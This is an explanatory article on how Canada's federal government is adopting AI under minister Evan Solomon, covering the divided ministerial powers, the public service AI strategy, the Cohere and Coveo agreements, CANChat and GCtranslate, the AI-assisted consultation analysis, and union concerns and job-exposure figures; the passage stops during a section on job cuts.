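# Evan Solomon on using AI in Canada's federal public service

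## Who decides how the federal government uses AI

Evan Solomon, a former journalist, was elected to the House of Commons in 2025. That May, Prime Minister Mark Carney made him Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. The Logic, a business news outlet, noted that he entered cabinet as a full minister rather than as one of the junior "secretaries of state" Carney had also created. Solomon argues that AI can speed up the government's own work and improve its services. However, he is not the minister who sets the rules for the federal public service, the staff of departments and agencies who are not political appointees and who would use these systems.

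Carney gave the instruction to use AI in government in a mandate letter to the whole cabinet on 21 May 2025. He told ministers that government had to raise its own productivity by "deploying AI at scale" and by putting results ahead of spending, in a sentence quoted by political scientists Andrea Lawlor and Marc André Bodet in Policy Options. Every minister with a department to run was therefore responsible for carrying out the instruction.

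### How the powers divide

Solomon leads national AI policy. He wrote the foreword to AI for All, the national strategy that Carney launched on 4 June 2026. Most of the strategy concerns businesses, research, skills and computing capacity rather than government offices.

Shafqat Ali is President of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that acts as the federal public service's employer and sets its rules. Its staff, the Treasury Board Secretariat, are responsible for the public service's own AI strategy and for the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the binding rules for systems that make or help to make administrative decisions. Ali also answers questions on the subject in Parliament. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), dated 18 June, officials drafted a reply for him on AI in the public service. They named the public service strategy as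 the guide for the work and did not mention AI for All, which was then two weeks old.

Joël Lightbound, the Minister of Government Transformation, Public Works and Procurement, is responsible for government purchasing. Since September 2026 he has also been responsible for a new agency that runs much of the government's technology. The Privy Council Office, the department that leads the public service, is a fourth centre of influence. The previous government set up an AI secretariat there in July 2024.

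The ministers have kept their posts. Solomon was still AI minister on 23 September 2026, when he spoke to reporters before a caucus meeting (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). Lightbound was speaking for his portfolio on 30 November. Ali took over the Treasury Board in the May 2025 cabinet and was still listed in that post on the Prime Minister of Canada's list of ministers in July 2026.

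Lawlor and Bodet describe Solomon's job differently. In their account, Carney appointed him to "oversee growth in the public sector's use of AI" as well as to build up the industry. That is a fair description of the political expectation, but his formal powers bear out little of it. Ali issues the rules that departments must follow, and Lightbound controls the central machinery for buying and running technology. Solomon can write commitments about government into a national strategy and press his colleagues to keep them. (Lawlor and Bodet also present his appointment as a response to the mandate letter, though by their own account Carney wrote to a cabinet he had already named.)

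### The public service AI strategy

Solomon inherited the main plan for AI inside government when he took office in May 2025. Ginette Petitpas Taylor, then President of the Treasury Board, had launched it at the University of Waterloo on 4 March 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first-ever Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the federal public service* (2025). Her officials had consulted unions, academics, industry, Indigenous organizations and the public between May and October 2024.

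The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* sets out a vision in which responsible adoption of AI improves public services, protects Canada's people and interests, makes government workplaces more efficient and speeds up scientific discovery. It has four principles. "Human centred" means that departments decide where to use AI based on the needs of the public and of public servants. "Collaborative" means that they work with each other and with outside partners. "Ready" means that they have the data, equipment, skills and policies needed to adopt AI safely. "Responsible" means that they tell people when and how the government uses AI, so that people can trust that the use is justified and fair.

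The strategy applies to any department under the government's main digital policy and covers AI systems at every stage of their life, whether officials built or bought them. Bodies with a national security exemption need not comply, though the government encourages them to. But the strategy covers only technologies "with adaptive capabilities after initial training". Many language models do not keep learning after their developers train them, so a strict reading might exclude them. That is almost certainly not the intent, since chatbots and translation tools are among the strategy's leading examples.

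The actions fall under four priorities: central capacity, policy and governance, talent and training, and transparency and engagement.

To build central capacity, the government promised an AI Centre of Expertise. Several departments already had technical teams that could build tools, but they told the Treasury Board Secretariat that they lacked help choosing problems that suit AI, judging whether the data were good enough, deciding whether to build or buy, and getting through the required assessments. The centre was to provide that help, share code and lessons between departments, and track adoption across government. It was also to show its value through a "lighthouse project", a tool that many departments could use and that would reveal the obstacles to adopting it widely. The Secretariat chose a translation system from the government's Translation Bureau, which had eight billion words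 for training.

The policy and governance priority requires departments to "think AI". Each department must identify three areas, programs or services with problems that AI has a high potential to solve. It must write its own AI strategy and give AI priority in its technology planning. It must also consider AI at the start of new initiatives, with matching changes to the papers departments use to ask cabinet for approval and money. This last requirement has the most force because a department cannot easily skip a step it must complete to get funding. However, the requirement is only to consider AI, and the drafters say they do not want adoption "at all costs". The same priority includes common rules for managing risk and an ethics review board to examine higher-risk projects.

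The government admitted that 30 per cent of its digital jobs were vacant and that its dependence on outside contractors was costly. It promised plans to train existing staff and recruit specialists.

The transparency priority includes the public register. For each AI system within the register's scope, the government promised to publish what data the system uses, how it uses that data, how its builders trained it, and what quality, privacy and security checks are in place. The register would exclude AI embedded in commercial products and systems that policy forbids officials to disclose. The government promised some other form of oversight for the systems officials cannot disclose. It also said it would name the AI capabilities it will not pursue.

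The Secretariat committed to renewing the strategy in 2027 and aims to update it every two years after that, with a quarterly progress tracker in between. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *The federal government is turning to AI to help it work better* that the strategy launched with no timelines or budgets for the rollout and no specific changes to how departments buy technology. Petitpas Taylor told him the strategy was a first step and a fuller plan would follow.

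The Government of Canada has since published a progress report on the first year. The report probably dates from the summer of 2026, since it cites AI for All but still describes the Office of Digital Transformation as a plan. The translation tool, now called GCtranslate, is the furthest along. After a pilot in seven institutions, a wider rollout began on 29 April 2026 and is due to reach 43 institutions and about 270,000 users, with full deployment by April 2027. The AI Register opened in November 2025. More than 31,000 employees signed up for introductory AI courses.

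The Centre of Expertise has made less progress. The Secretariat "acted as an AI hub", giving guidance and hands-on help, which officials describe as groundwork for a more formal centre later. More than a year after the launch, the first item on the list was still a role filled by the Secretariat's staff and not yet a standing body. The report also describes other problems. Rigid procurement and a shortage of computing power slowed some projects, and compulsory registration of AI projects improved oversight but made more work for the teams. In the coming year officials intend to move from pilots to government-wide use, and they have begun to merge the AI strategy with the government's data strategy.

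### What AI for All adds

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, better known as AI for All, devotes only three paragraphs and two actions to public services, under the pillar on adoption and shared prosperity. In that section, the Government of Canada promises to "lead by example", to use AI to relieve public servants of administrative burden, and to process applications faster.

It also promises a human in the loop, meaning a person who oversees or makes the decision that an AI system supports. The stated purpose is "strong oversight of meaningful decisions and tasks". The passage doesn't define which decisions are meaningful or specify what the person must do. The term covers an official who reads the whole file before deciding and, in a weaker sense, one who approves a batch of recommendations at the end of the day. Departments have to look to the Treasury Board's directive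 for enforceable rules.

The two actions are more concrete. One is meant to help the government buy and deliver AI faster across its departments through the Office of Digital Transformation. The other, the Prime Minister's Innovation Fellows Program, is meant to bring in technical specialists so the government can judge, buy and run AI systems with its own people.

Compared with the 2025 strategy, AI for All adds an organization to do the buying and a new route for recruits. It also gives more weight to supporting industry. The government said in 2025 that it would support Canadian suppliers "where possible", but in 2026 it wanted to be an "anchor customer", whose early orders help a young company grow. The 2025 strategy still covers nearly everything else: the duty to consider AI, the risk rules, staff training, the register and the measurement of results. The progress report similarly describes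 the national strategy as setting the direction and the public service strategy as supplying the governance, talent and infrastructure to follow it.

The two overlap in procurement, where a quicker procedure may well not be enough. The government already had a list of approved AI suppliers to speed up contracts of up to $9 million. Hemmadi reported in March 2025 that about 145 firms had qualified for it but departments had bought very little. If officials do not know what they need, or cannot tell a good product from a bad one, the fellows may matter more than a quicker procedure.

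### The Office of Digital Transformation

The government announced the Office in its November 2025 budget, alongside plans for a smaller public service, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada Budget sets out plans to modernise government* (2025). Carney launched it on 3 September 2026 under a new name, Digital Transformation Canada. Lightbound, not Solomon, is responsible for the agency, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (2026). It takes in Shared Services Canada, which runs common computer systems for departments, along with the Canadian Digital Service and "selected functions" from the Treasury Board Secretariat and the procurement department. Its tasks are to spread shared tools across government, give public servants better ones, and use federal purchasing to help Canadian technology firms.

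The budget of 5 November 2026 included $1 billion over five years for a Government Transformation Fund to pay for technology projects, according to Pringle (2026) in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*. Pringle quotes a description of the agency's role, which is to "lead the adoption of AI and other emerging technologies". Pringle also reports $17.6 million over the same period for a fellowship for outside experts, apparently the one promised in AI for All. Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, puts the fellowship at $21.8 million and complains that the government has not explained which projects the transformation fund will support.

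AI is only part of the agency's job. On 30 November, Lightbound complained that federal portals have 90 different ways to sign in, a count he took from the auditor general. He wants a single entry point, according to *'Digital transformation' office to make federal sites more user-friendly* (Morrison, 2026). The agency's chief executive, Patrick Pichette, told a Commons committee that he would start with high-volume services and use digital tools and AI to simplify work inside government.

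Pichette was Google's chief financial officer from 2008 to 2015. Members of Parliament questioned him closely about his more recent ties to Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, and the investment firm Inovia Capital. He sat on Cohere's board from 2025 until September 2026 and was a partner at Inovia. According to The Canadian Press' *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026), he told the committee that he had "cut all ties" with Cohere and resigned from Inovia, that he was placing his remaining interest in a blind trust, and that he was working with the ethics commissioner. The questions were reasonable because his agency will buy AI and has instructions to favour Canadian suppliers.

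On 3 December the government named Diederik van Liere, until then chief technology officer of the financial company Wealthsimple, to a similar post under Pichette (The Canadian Press, *Ottawa taps Wealthsimple's chief tech officer to streamline government services*, 2026). When Carney appointed Pichette, Hemmadi (2026) noted in *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency* that Pichette had led Inovia's investment in Wealthsimple.

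The new agency may also change the balance between ministers. In an October commentary, *Implementing AI in Government*, Governance Matters (2026) interprets the reorganization as a decision to put digital policy and money in one place, and approves of it as a remedy for having too many players. If that is right, some influence over AI is passing from Ali's officials to Lightbound's. How much depends on which functions leave the Treasury Board Secretariat, and Carney's announcement did not list them. The legislation to establish the agency is in Bill C-43, the *Budget 2026 Implementation Act, No. 1*, which by the end of November had passed only first reading, the formal step that introduces a bill.

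## Solomon's case for AI in government: speed, better services and Canadian suppliers

Solomon's argument for using AI in government has changed little since the summer of 2025. He argues that the government has more work than it can get through and that AI can take over some of the slow parts, so the public should get faster and better service. "AI is meant to enhance the capability of our government to serve Canadians," he told MPs on 2 February 2026, according to the Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence* (2026).

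He also thinks the government should use what it promotes. Three days later he told the ethics committee that the public would want its AI minister to use the tools he was trying to make responsible, according to the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026). Under the national strategy, the government asks Canadian businesses to adopt AI, and it would be in a poor position to ask if it avoided the technology itself. It would also learn less about where the tools fail. According to Nichols (2026), in *Q&A*, Solomon compared AI in July with rural broadband, public broadcasting and school pencils, all things that governments have paid to make available to everyone.

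Solomon ties both points to industrial policy. The government buys a great deal of technology anyway, and buying some of it from Canadian firms gives them revenue and a customer they can cite when they sell abroad. He told the science committee that Canada should own its intellectual property and not "pay rent" on other countries' material. He told the ethics committee that "sovereignty is a form of safety", and in November he warned against leaving AI to "people we don't know or don't trust" (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*).

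These aims can conflict, because a public servant who wants the best available tool will not always choose the same product as a minister who wants to build up Canadian firms.

### The agreements with Cohere and Coveo

On 19 August 2025 Solomon and Lightbound signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere. The two sides agreed to explore where departments could use AI in their operations and to build Canada's ability to use and export the technology, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). The memorandum was non-binding. Solomon's spokesperson, Sofia Ouslis, said it had no "financial component" and no formal deadlines, according to Global News' *Ottawa taps Canadian tech firm for ideas on using AI*.

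In December, Shared Services Canada and Solomon's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), signed a memorandum of understanding with Coveo, a Quebec company whose technology helps chatbots give better answers. Solomon and Lightbound announced it in the Government of Canada's *Canada signs memorandum of understanding with Coveo to advance AI innovation* (2025). A background note from the Government of Canada (2025) lists enterprise search, personalized recommendations, generative AI and "agentic" AI as areas the signatories will explore. An agentic system carries out a series of steps toward a goal, such as fetching the data for a report, formatting it and sending it on for approval.

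Solomon said that month that the memoranda "are leading toward contracts" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere's tech for its internal AI assistant*). This was true for Cohere. Shared Services Canada had already bought a one-year licence for Command A, Cohere's flagship language model, for $339,000 in November 2025, without competition (Shared Services Canada, *Contract Details*). In March 2026 the department signed another sole-sourced software contract with Cohere for $1,356,000, exactly four times the first price. Cohere charges the department a flat fee for each running copy of the model, so the new contract may pay for four copies.

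ISED also became a customer. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* that up to 1,400 of its roughly 5,900 employees were to get North, a Cohere platform on which staff can set up agents to search, summarize, draft and handle routine tasks. CanadaBuys' *Cohere Inc. (North) for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* lists the 12-month subscription at $965,790, which is about $690 a person if all 1,400 use it.

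The North contract was also non-competitive. In February, Conservative MP Tony Baldinelli had asked Solomon whether Cohere's work would involve an open and fair procurement process. Solomon replied that the company was going through "the exact, proper channels". That may well be true, since trade agreements let a government skip competition when a supplier holds exclusive rights, the reason officials gave for North. But nearly every software company holds exclusive rights to its own product, so the exemption does not prove that no other firm could have done the job.

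Coveo seems to have gained less so far. The government does not appear to have announced a contract under that memorandum.

The three disclosed Cohere contracts total about $2.7 million. (Cohere has also worked for the Communications Security Establishment, the electronic intelligence agency, which will not give details.) The government is therefore still a minor customer, but it is a major investor. On 29 October 2026 Carney committed up to $1.6 billion for a share of the company, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there by 2030 and commit at least $1.7 billion to computing infrastructure in the country. The government will pay in stages and report on progress. Commenting on the investment, Solomon said entrepreneurs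 "should not have to leave Canada" to succeed.

The investment makes it harder to defend the purchasing as a neutral choice. Lucy Hargreaves of the policy group Build Canada, whom Soltys quotes, complained that the federal government now owns, funds and regulates the firms it buys from. A department that rejects Cohere's product now hurts a company that the government partly owns, or soon will. The suppliers also had a say in the policy. Cohere's chief AI officer and Coveo's executive chairman sat on the task force that advised Solomon on the national strategy, as did Pichette, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). Task force members urged the government to act as an early adopter or anchor customer. The idea is respectable and has many supporters, but some of the people giving this advice had products to sell.

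Michael Cooper, another Conservative, disputed that supporting a Canadian company keeps the money in Canada. In 2025 the government announced up to $240 million for Cohere's computing capacity. Cooper told the ethics committee that the money had gone on to CoreWeave, an American company, to build and operate a data centre. He asked why the government had not required a Canadian operator. Solomon answered that Cohere has Canadian jobs, headquarters and intellectual property, and that it was not his place to tell chief executives how to run a business. His answer leaves a gap in the case for Canadian suppliers, because the government can't be sure how much of the benefit stays in Canada if it sets no conditions on what a supplier does next, though the October investment does have such conditions.

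### CANChat and GCtranslate

When MPs asked Solomon about AI inside government, he named two tools. One was CANChat, the federal version of ChatGPT, which Shared Services Canada has been developing since 2023. Public servants use it to draft emails and memos, do research and analyze data. Shared Services Canada warns that it can make mistakes and that its output needs review. Part of the case for CANChat is that it could draw public servants away from commercial products. Stephen Burt, then the federal chief data officer, said in June 2025 that many were already using ChatGPT and similar products, and that CANChat would have to be as good to win them over.

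By February 2026, about 11,500 employees in 20 departments had signed up for the tool, and Shared Services planned to start the wider rollout by the end of March. In May, its chief financial officer, Scott Davis, told a committee that the department was still working to begin deployment that spring, according to Shared Services Canada's *Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates (OGGO)* (2026). Sign-ups are a weak measure because they do not show how often employees use the tool or whether it helps them.

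CANChat users can choose a model from Cohere, a Canadian company, or American models such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5. Shared Services recommends Llama for professional correspondence, Gemini for summaries and coding, and GPT-5 for research and other multi-step problems. It suggests Cohere's model for generating text and running agents. The department's decision to offer American models is sensible for users but somewhat weakens the policy of buying Canadian.

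In May officials described the five suppliers they had approved for office AI tools as Canadian vendors. Three months earlier Hemmadi had found IBM and Microsoft on the list, along with OpenText, the Ottawa start-up Copoly.ai and a partnership of two smaller firms. Unless the list changed in between, officials were probably counting the Canadian subsidiaries of American companies as Canadian.

GCtranslate, the translation tool, had translated about 380 million words by 30 June 2026, a little over a year after its launch, and 69 federal organizations could use it, according to the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*. The bureau's professionals translated about 253 million words in the year to the end of March.

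Multiplying those 380 million words by a translator's rate would give a poor estimate of the money saved. "You cannot compare manual translations with AI translations," Zepporah Toh, an official who works on the tool, said in a talk for the Canada School of Public Service. Public servants use GCtranslate for routine text, much of which would never have gone to a professional. The mix of languages also suggests this. About 30 per cent of GCtranslate's output is from French into English, compared with 7 per cent for the professionals, probably because English-speaking staff use it to read what colleagues have written. That is useful in a bilingual public service, and it supports Solomon's claim about better work more than any claim about cheaper work.

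The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) says GCtranslate will "help create efficiencies", and its *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* says the tool spares departments the expense of building or buying their own. Neither document gives an amount for the savings.

### Eight days instead of eight months

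Solomon's most concrete example is the 30-day public consultation on the national AI strategy that his own department, ISED, held in October 2025. More than 11,300 people and organizations gave about 64,600 responses to 26 questions. Solomon told the science committee that AI had processed the responses in about eight days, which could otherwise have taken eight or nine months. Three days later, he gave the ethics committee an estimate of "eight to 10 months" without AI.

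According to ISED's consultation report, staff first used SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool, to pick out keywords, topics and sentiment. They then built a "classification pipeline" from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned up each response and sorted it into themes and subthemes. People checked the work at several stages, and ISED reported that the pipeline assigned at least 90 per cent of responses to the right "intent", meaning what the respondent was asking for. Outside researchers commented on the method and suggested ways to find minority opinions. The department then drafted its report partly from the models' output, paraphrasing some passages and copying others.

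A 90 per cent success rate is respectable for open-ended survey answers, but across the whole set it would still leave as many as 6,500 responses misclassified. Random errors would hardly change a list of the most common themes. If the models tended to misread unusual or technical answers, however, minority views would be misrepresented most. ISED did not disclose its prompts or explain how it defined success, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*.

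Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, put objections to Solomon on 5 February. He said that ISED had accepted anonymous responses, so anyone could have used AI to flood the consultation, and that the models might have biases that would affect the summaries. He quoted the sociologist Jonathan Roberge, who likened an AI-written report on AI to a dog chewing its own tail. He also cited an open letter from 160 academics, lawyers, experts and civil society groups, who accused the government of "contrived urgency", of asking leading survey questions and of leaving human rights and civil liberties representatives off the task force.

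Solomon replied that the AI summaries "were not determinative" and that "real humans engaged". He said that he and his team had read the task force reports themselves and that the strategy was still open to influence. He did not address the possibility of AI-written submissions, and ISED's account of its method describes no check for them. He also distinguished the task force reports, which people had read, from the public responses, which AI had helped to sort. But according to ISED's report, staff ran the task force reports through the same pipeline.

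The signatories of the open letter objected to the design of the consultation, and they wrote before ISED published anything about its use of AI. Some of them boycotted the consultation and started their own "People's Consultation on AI", as Scassa recounts in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. This raises a different problem from the other objections, because sorting the responses, whether by hand or by AI, can't recover the views of people who refused to take part.

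There is some evidence that the summaries were biased. Geist (2026), a law professor, had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarize all 32 task force reports and compared the results with the official summary. He found that the government had softened direct advice from experts and created "an illusion of consensus". His test compared one set of AI summaries with another, so it can't establish which was more faithful, or whether the models or officials softened the advice. Attard-Frost, a political scientist, reached a similar conclusion in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* by reading the official summary, which recommends both strong regulation and faster, lighter regulation without indicating how many people wanted either. Attard-Frost also objected that respondents could not opt out of AI processing, and that three of the four models in a supposedly "Canadian-centred" system were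 American.

BetaKit, a technology news site, then counted keywords in the submissions and found a divided public. Solomon's office referred the site's reporters to the published data but did not say how the government had weighted the responses, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*.

ISED deserves credit for making these criticisms possible by naming the models and publishing the task force reports and the public responses (with names removed). Scassa thinks other departments have almost certainly used AI on consultations without telling anyone, and she wants ISED's openness to become standard practice. She also warns that a technical description can make a summary seem more objective than it is.

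Solomon's phrase "not determinative" is fair in the sense that no model decided what the strategy would contain. But few people in government can have read all 64,600 responses, and those who relied on the summary would have had little way of noticing what it left out.

The time saved is also hard to judge. Solomon gave no source for the eight months and did not say how many people would have done the work. If a reader needs two minutes for each response, one person would take just over a year, two people about seven months, and a team of ten roughly six weeks. His estimate is plausible for a very small team. AI would still have been much faster than a team of ten, but it would have saved only weeks.

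The whole exercise took longer than eight days, because AI shortened one step while others delayed the process. The consultation closed on 31 October 2025, and ISED published its summary three months later, on 2 February 2026. Solomon had planned to release the strategy by the end of 2025 but postponed it because of the volume of submissions. In February he promised it by the end of March, and Carney launched it in June.

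### The cost of adoption and the missing savings

Vincent Ho, a Conservative MP, asked Solomon at the science committee how much adopting AI would cost the government. Solomon gave no figure but said that investing in Canadian technology companies was important and that all purchases would follow the proper processes. When Ho asked for an example of savings, Solomon returned to the consultation and said that cutting a task from eight months to eight days "frees us up to do other things".

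That is a gain in capacity, and it may be worth having, but it reduces spending only if the government then employs fewer people or buys less from contractors. Solomon would not say how jobs would be affected.

The best public estimate of federal AI spending, roughly $831 million between January 2023 and early March 2026, is a poor guide to what Solomon's plans will cost. Jagsharan Singh Mahal, also a Conservative MP, asked departments what they had spent over that period, and The Canadian Press added up the replies in a story carried by CKPG Today. Some departments answered in U.S. dollars or monthly fees, and others supplied no information. ISED and the procurement department were the biggest spenders because of agreements with Cohere and with Dayforce, which supplies pay software. The Cohere item is presumably the $240 million for computing capacity, which was industrial support and not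 the price of a tool for public servants.

The government hired Dayforce to replace Phoenix, the pay system that critics of the AI plans cite as a warning. When the government introduced Phoenix in 2016, it expected to save $70 million a year by automating and centralizing the pay of federal employees. The system has cost billions of dollars, and it overpaid some employees, underpaid others and left some with no pay.

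Comparing the tools Solomon cites to Phoenix is unfair. Phoenix replaced the old pay system, so employees had nothing to fall back on when it failed. Nobody has to use CANChat, the Cohere licences last a year, and a bad draft does far less harm than a missing paycheque. The comparison becomes fairer as departments move from drafting emails with AI to using it to process applications faster, as the government has promised.

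Phoenix also shows the danger of counting savings before a system has delivered them, and there are signs of that already. Shared Services Canada is cutting $156.4 million from its 2026–27 budget under the government's spending review. Officials listed AI, automation and modernized business processes among four sources of the savings, but did not say how much would come from AI. An earlier list of how the department would save $318.5 million a year covered licences, telephone lines, contractors and old data centres, but not AI, according to Shared Services Canada's *Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates*. Davis told MPs in May that the department needed more resources because of growing demands, particularly from cyber security and AI.

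The government does not appear to have published a measured saving from AI in the public service, either in dollars or in staff time checked against a baseline. It has published counts of words translated, accounts opened and courses taken, along with Solomon's estimate of eight days. Some savings may well be real, since tools that draft and translate routine text almost certainly save some people some time. To measure the savings, a department would have to record how long a task took before it introduced the tool, and then count the time staff spend checking the results.

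## Will AI replace public servants?

Ministers do not present AI as a way to employ fewer people, although employers would normally look to salaries for savings from automation. In the public service strategy, the Government of Canada describes AI as a way to automate routine tasks and free public servants for "more complex and critical work". Lightbound repeated the argument when he launched the GCtranslate pilot in September 2025. In the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025), he promised more time for "high-impact work".

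The argument is reasonable but incomplete. A department can use the time AI saves to do more work or to employ fewer people, depending on how much work is waiting and how much money it has. The federal government has backlogs, but it has also decided to cut its workforce by about a tenth.

### What Solomon and Burt have said

Solomon seems to have said very little in public about what AI will do to federal jobs. Mahal, the Conservative MP who asked departments about their AI spending, raised the subject at the science committee in February 2026. While asking about a Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) chatbot that did badly in an audit, he suggested to Solomon that it was "technically doing the job of a CRA agent". Solomon replied that it was "a little more difficult" for him to comment because the CRA, unlike the broader public service, was not subject to Treasury Board rules, according to openparliament.ca's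 *Evidence of meeting #22 for Science and Research in the 45th Parliament*. Mahal thought Solomon was dodging the question and moved on to the minister's qualifications for the post.

Solomon's point was reasonable, since the CRA is separate from the core public service and negotiates its own union contracts. But Mahal had asked what the chatbot does, not whose rules apply to it, and the fair answer to that question was probably "in part". A chatbot that correctly answers a simple tax question saves an agent a call, but whether the agency then needs fewer agents depends on how many other calls are waiting.

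Solomon has been more forthcoming about jobs in the wider economy. A few months after he took office, a Maclean's interviewer asked him about a Toronto company that had laid off almost a quarter of its staff after finding efficiencies with AI. He said in the interview, *Evan Solomon Is the Opposite of an AI Doomer*, that there was "no consensus that AI is going to displace mass numbers of jobs". He conceded that technology would sometimes replace workers but said that it mostly created new opportunities. His argument was about private companies, where new firms can hire people whom others let go. It does not apply to the federal government, which has set a target for shrinking its workforce, so it does not show what he thinks will happen to federal jobs.

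Stephen Burt, then the chief data officer, was more direct. Morrison reports in *Some public service jobs will be cut as Ottawa adopts AI* that when Burt was asked in September 2025 whether AI would lead to job losses in the public service, he answered, "I think there will be some". He could not say how many or where. He said the goal would be to give employees the chance to retrain and change jobs, and that the government should be open with them where it saw losses coming. He also described AI as only one part of a larger drive for efficiency. Burt was an official and was not announcing a policy, but he admitted that he expected job losses, which ministers have avoided doing. Solomon does not appear to have endorsed or contradicted him.

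### What the unions want

The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC) represents more than 80,000 professionals, most of them federal employees. On the day AI for All launched, the union responded with *"AI for all" holds little for public sector workers* (2026). It objected mainly that the government had not said how many federal jobs AI could affect, change or eliminate, guaranteed retraining for the people affected, or promised to consult unions before departments introduced AI. PIPSC fears that departments will use the technology to cut jobs, intensify workloads, "deskill" professional work and watch employees more closely.

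PIPSC's president, Sean O'Reilly, is not opposed to AI in government, and told Morrison that it could probably take over some "mundane tasks". But he objects that the government tells unions about new systems "usually after the fact". Burt told Morrison that officials spent "a fair amount of time" talking to unions about AI. Both may be right, because many of those talks could have taken place after decisions were made. PIPSC has asked for regular consultation with Solomon, Lightbound and Ali, union seats on the government's AI advisory committee, and a permanent joint committee to oversee AI in the public sector.

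The National Union of Public and General Employees (NUPGE) made a similar criticism of AI for All. In *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026), it welcomed the idea that workers should help shape how their workplaces adopt AI, but pointed out that the government had proposed nothing to strengthen workers' bargaining rights.

The Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC), with more than 245,000 members, is trying to get protections into its contracts. PSAC published its demands on 12 June 2026:

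- Technological change must "augment — not replace" the work of employees.
- Managers may not use automated systems to make or support decisions on hiring, discipline or conditions of employment.
- The employer must limit electronic surveillance used to monitor performance, assess productivity or discipline workers.
- Employees are never personally liable for errors, inaccuracies or unintended bias that result from AI tools.
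- All employees get continuing training, and the employer builds expertise inside the public service before it turns to outside technology companies.
- A joint national committee reviews the risks of new technology to privacy, safety and psychological health.

The first demand would be the hardest to apply. If a tool does a third of the work of each of three clerks, it has augmented all three, but the department now needs only two. A clause forbidding layoffs caused by new technology would be harder to win but easier to enforce.

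The demand that employees never be held liable for AI errors deserves more attention than it gets. Under AI for All, a person is to stay in the loop for meaningful decisions, and that employee could be blamed for mistakes. An officer who has to approve dozens of recommendations a day can't check them all properly. The government could reasonably object that "never" goes too far, since someone who ignores an obvious error should be held responsible. A narrower rule could protect employees who followed the required checks.

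PSAC also says managers have turned down employees who asked for AI training, and that some have encouraged staff to use unvetted tools even with sensitive data, but it gives no numbers or examples. The 31,000 sign-ups for introductory courses show that training exists, but not that everyone who wants it can get it.

### The 180-day clause

PSAC says Article 24 of its federal collective agreements already requires management to give at least 180 days' written notice of technological change, and to consult the union meaningfully, before making changes that affect employees' jobs.

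As PSAC describes it, the clause gives the union a warning and six months to discuss a change, after which management can go ahead. This explains why PSAC wants stronger language. The clause may also cover less than the union implies. PSAC tells members that management "cannot simply add new software" to their regular work, but the duty it describes applies to changes that affect their jobs. A system that sorts benefit files before an officer sees them is much more likely to be covered than CANChat, which staff can ignore and which might well fall outside the clause. PSAC says that Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC) already uses automated file sorting, but doesn't say whether the department gave notice or the union filed a grievance.

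In June, PSAC was negotiating with the Treasury Board for four groups of employees, and separately with the CRA and Parks Canada. It expected to make similar demands for border officers and food inspectors later in the year. As of early December 2026, neither the union nor the government appears to have announced an agreement on any of the AI proposals.

### What "58 per cent exposed" means

The most commonly cited figure in this debate is an estimate from the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University. In *Adoption Ready?*, Dobbs, Li and colleagues (2025) took 2021 census data on public-sector workers and scored each of more than 500 occupations on "exposure" and "complementarity". Exposure is the likelihood that people in the occupation will have to deal with AI in their daily work. The researchers calculated it from progress in ten applications of AI, including language modelling,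 translation, image recognition and video games. Complementarity is the likelihood that AI will help these people with their tasks rather than take them over.

They found that 58 per cent of federal workers were in occupations with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it, twice the share in the whole Canadian workforce (29 per cent). The federal share is higher mainly because the government employs so many people in business, finance and administration, such as administrative assistants, accountants and human resources staff. Another 28 per cent of federal workers were highly exposed but more likely to get help from AI than to lose tasks to it.

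The press article *'We should be embracing change'* (Glass, 2025) misreported the result, saying that 58 per cent of federal bureaucrats were very likely to cross paths with AI. The Dais's scores put that share at 86 per cent. The 58 per cent are those whose tasks AI is more likely to replace.

The figure counts people in certain occupations, though, and does not forecast job losses. A human resources adviser who no longer fills in forms may still have plenty of other work. The scores also don't account for whether a department has usable data, the money to buy a system or the legal authority to automate a decision. But the exposure method dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and rates abilities separately, so it could understate what agentic tools can do.

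Fifty-eight per cent of today's federal workforce would be about 200,000 people, roughly five times the number of jobs the government plans to cut, so the estimate can't show that AI is behind the cuts. It is more useful as a guide to who needs retraining. Dobbs and colleagues recommend that governments start with repetitive, low-risk tasks in which AI helps existing staff, and plan with unions for the people it displaces, an approach close to what PIPSC wants.

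### The job cuts and the reasons the government gives

People often confuse three figures for the cuts. The November 2025 budget set a target of about 330,000 employees by 2028–29, almost 40,000 below the peak of 367,772 in March 2024. Nearly 10,000 of those jobs had gone by March 2025, leaving 28,000 to cut, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Federal government to cut another 28,000 public service jobs by 2029* (2025). The government's spending review accounts for about 16,000 of the 28,000. The rest would presumably come from not replacing people who leave for other reasons.

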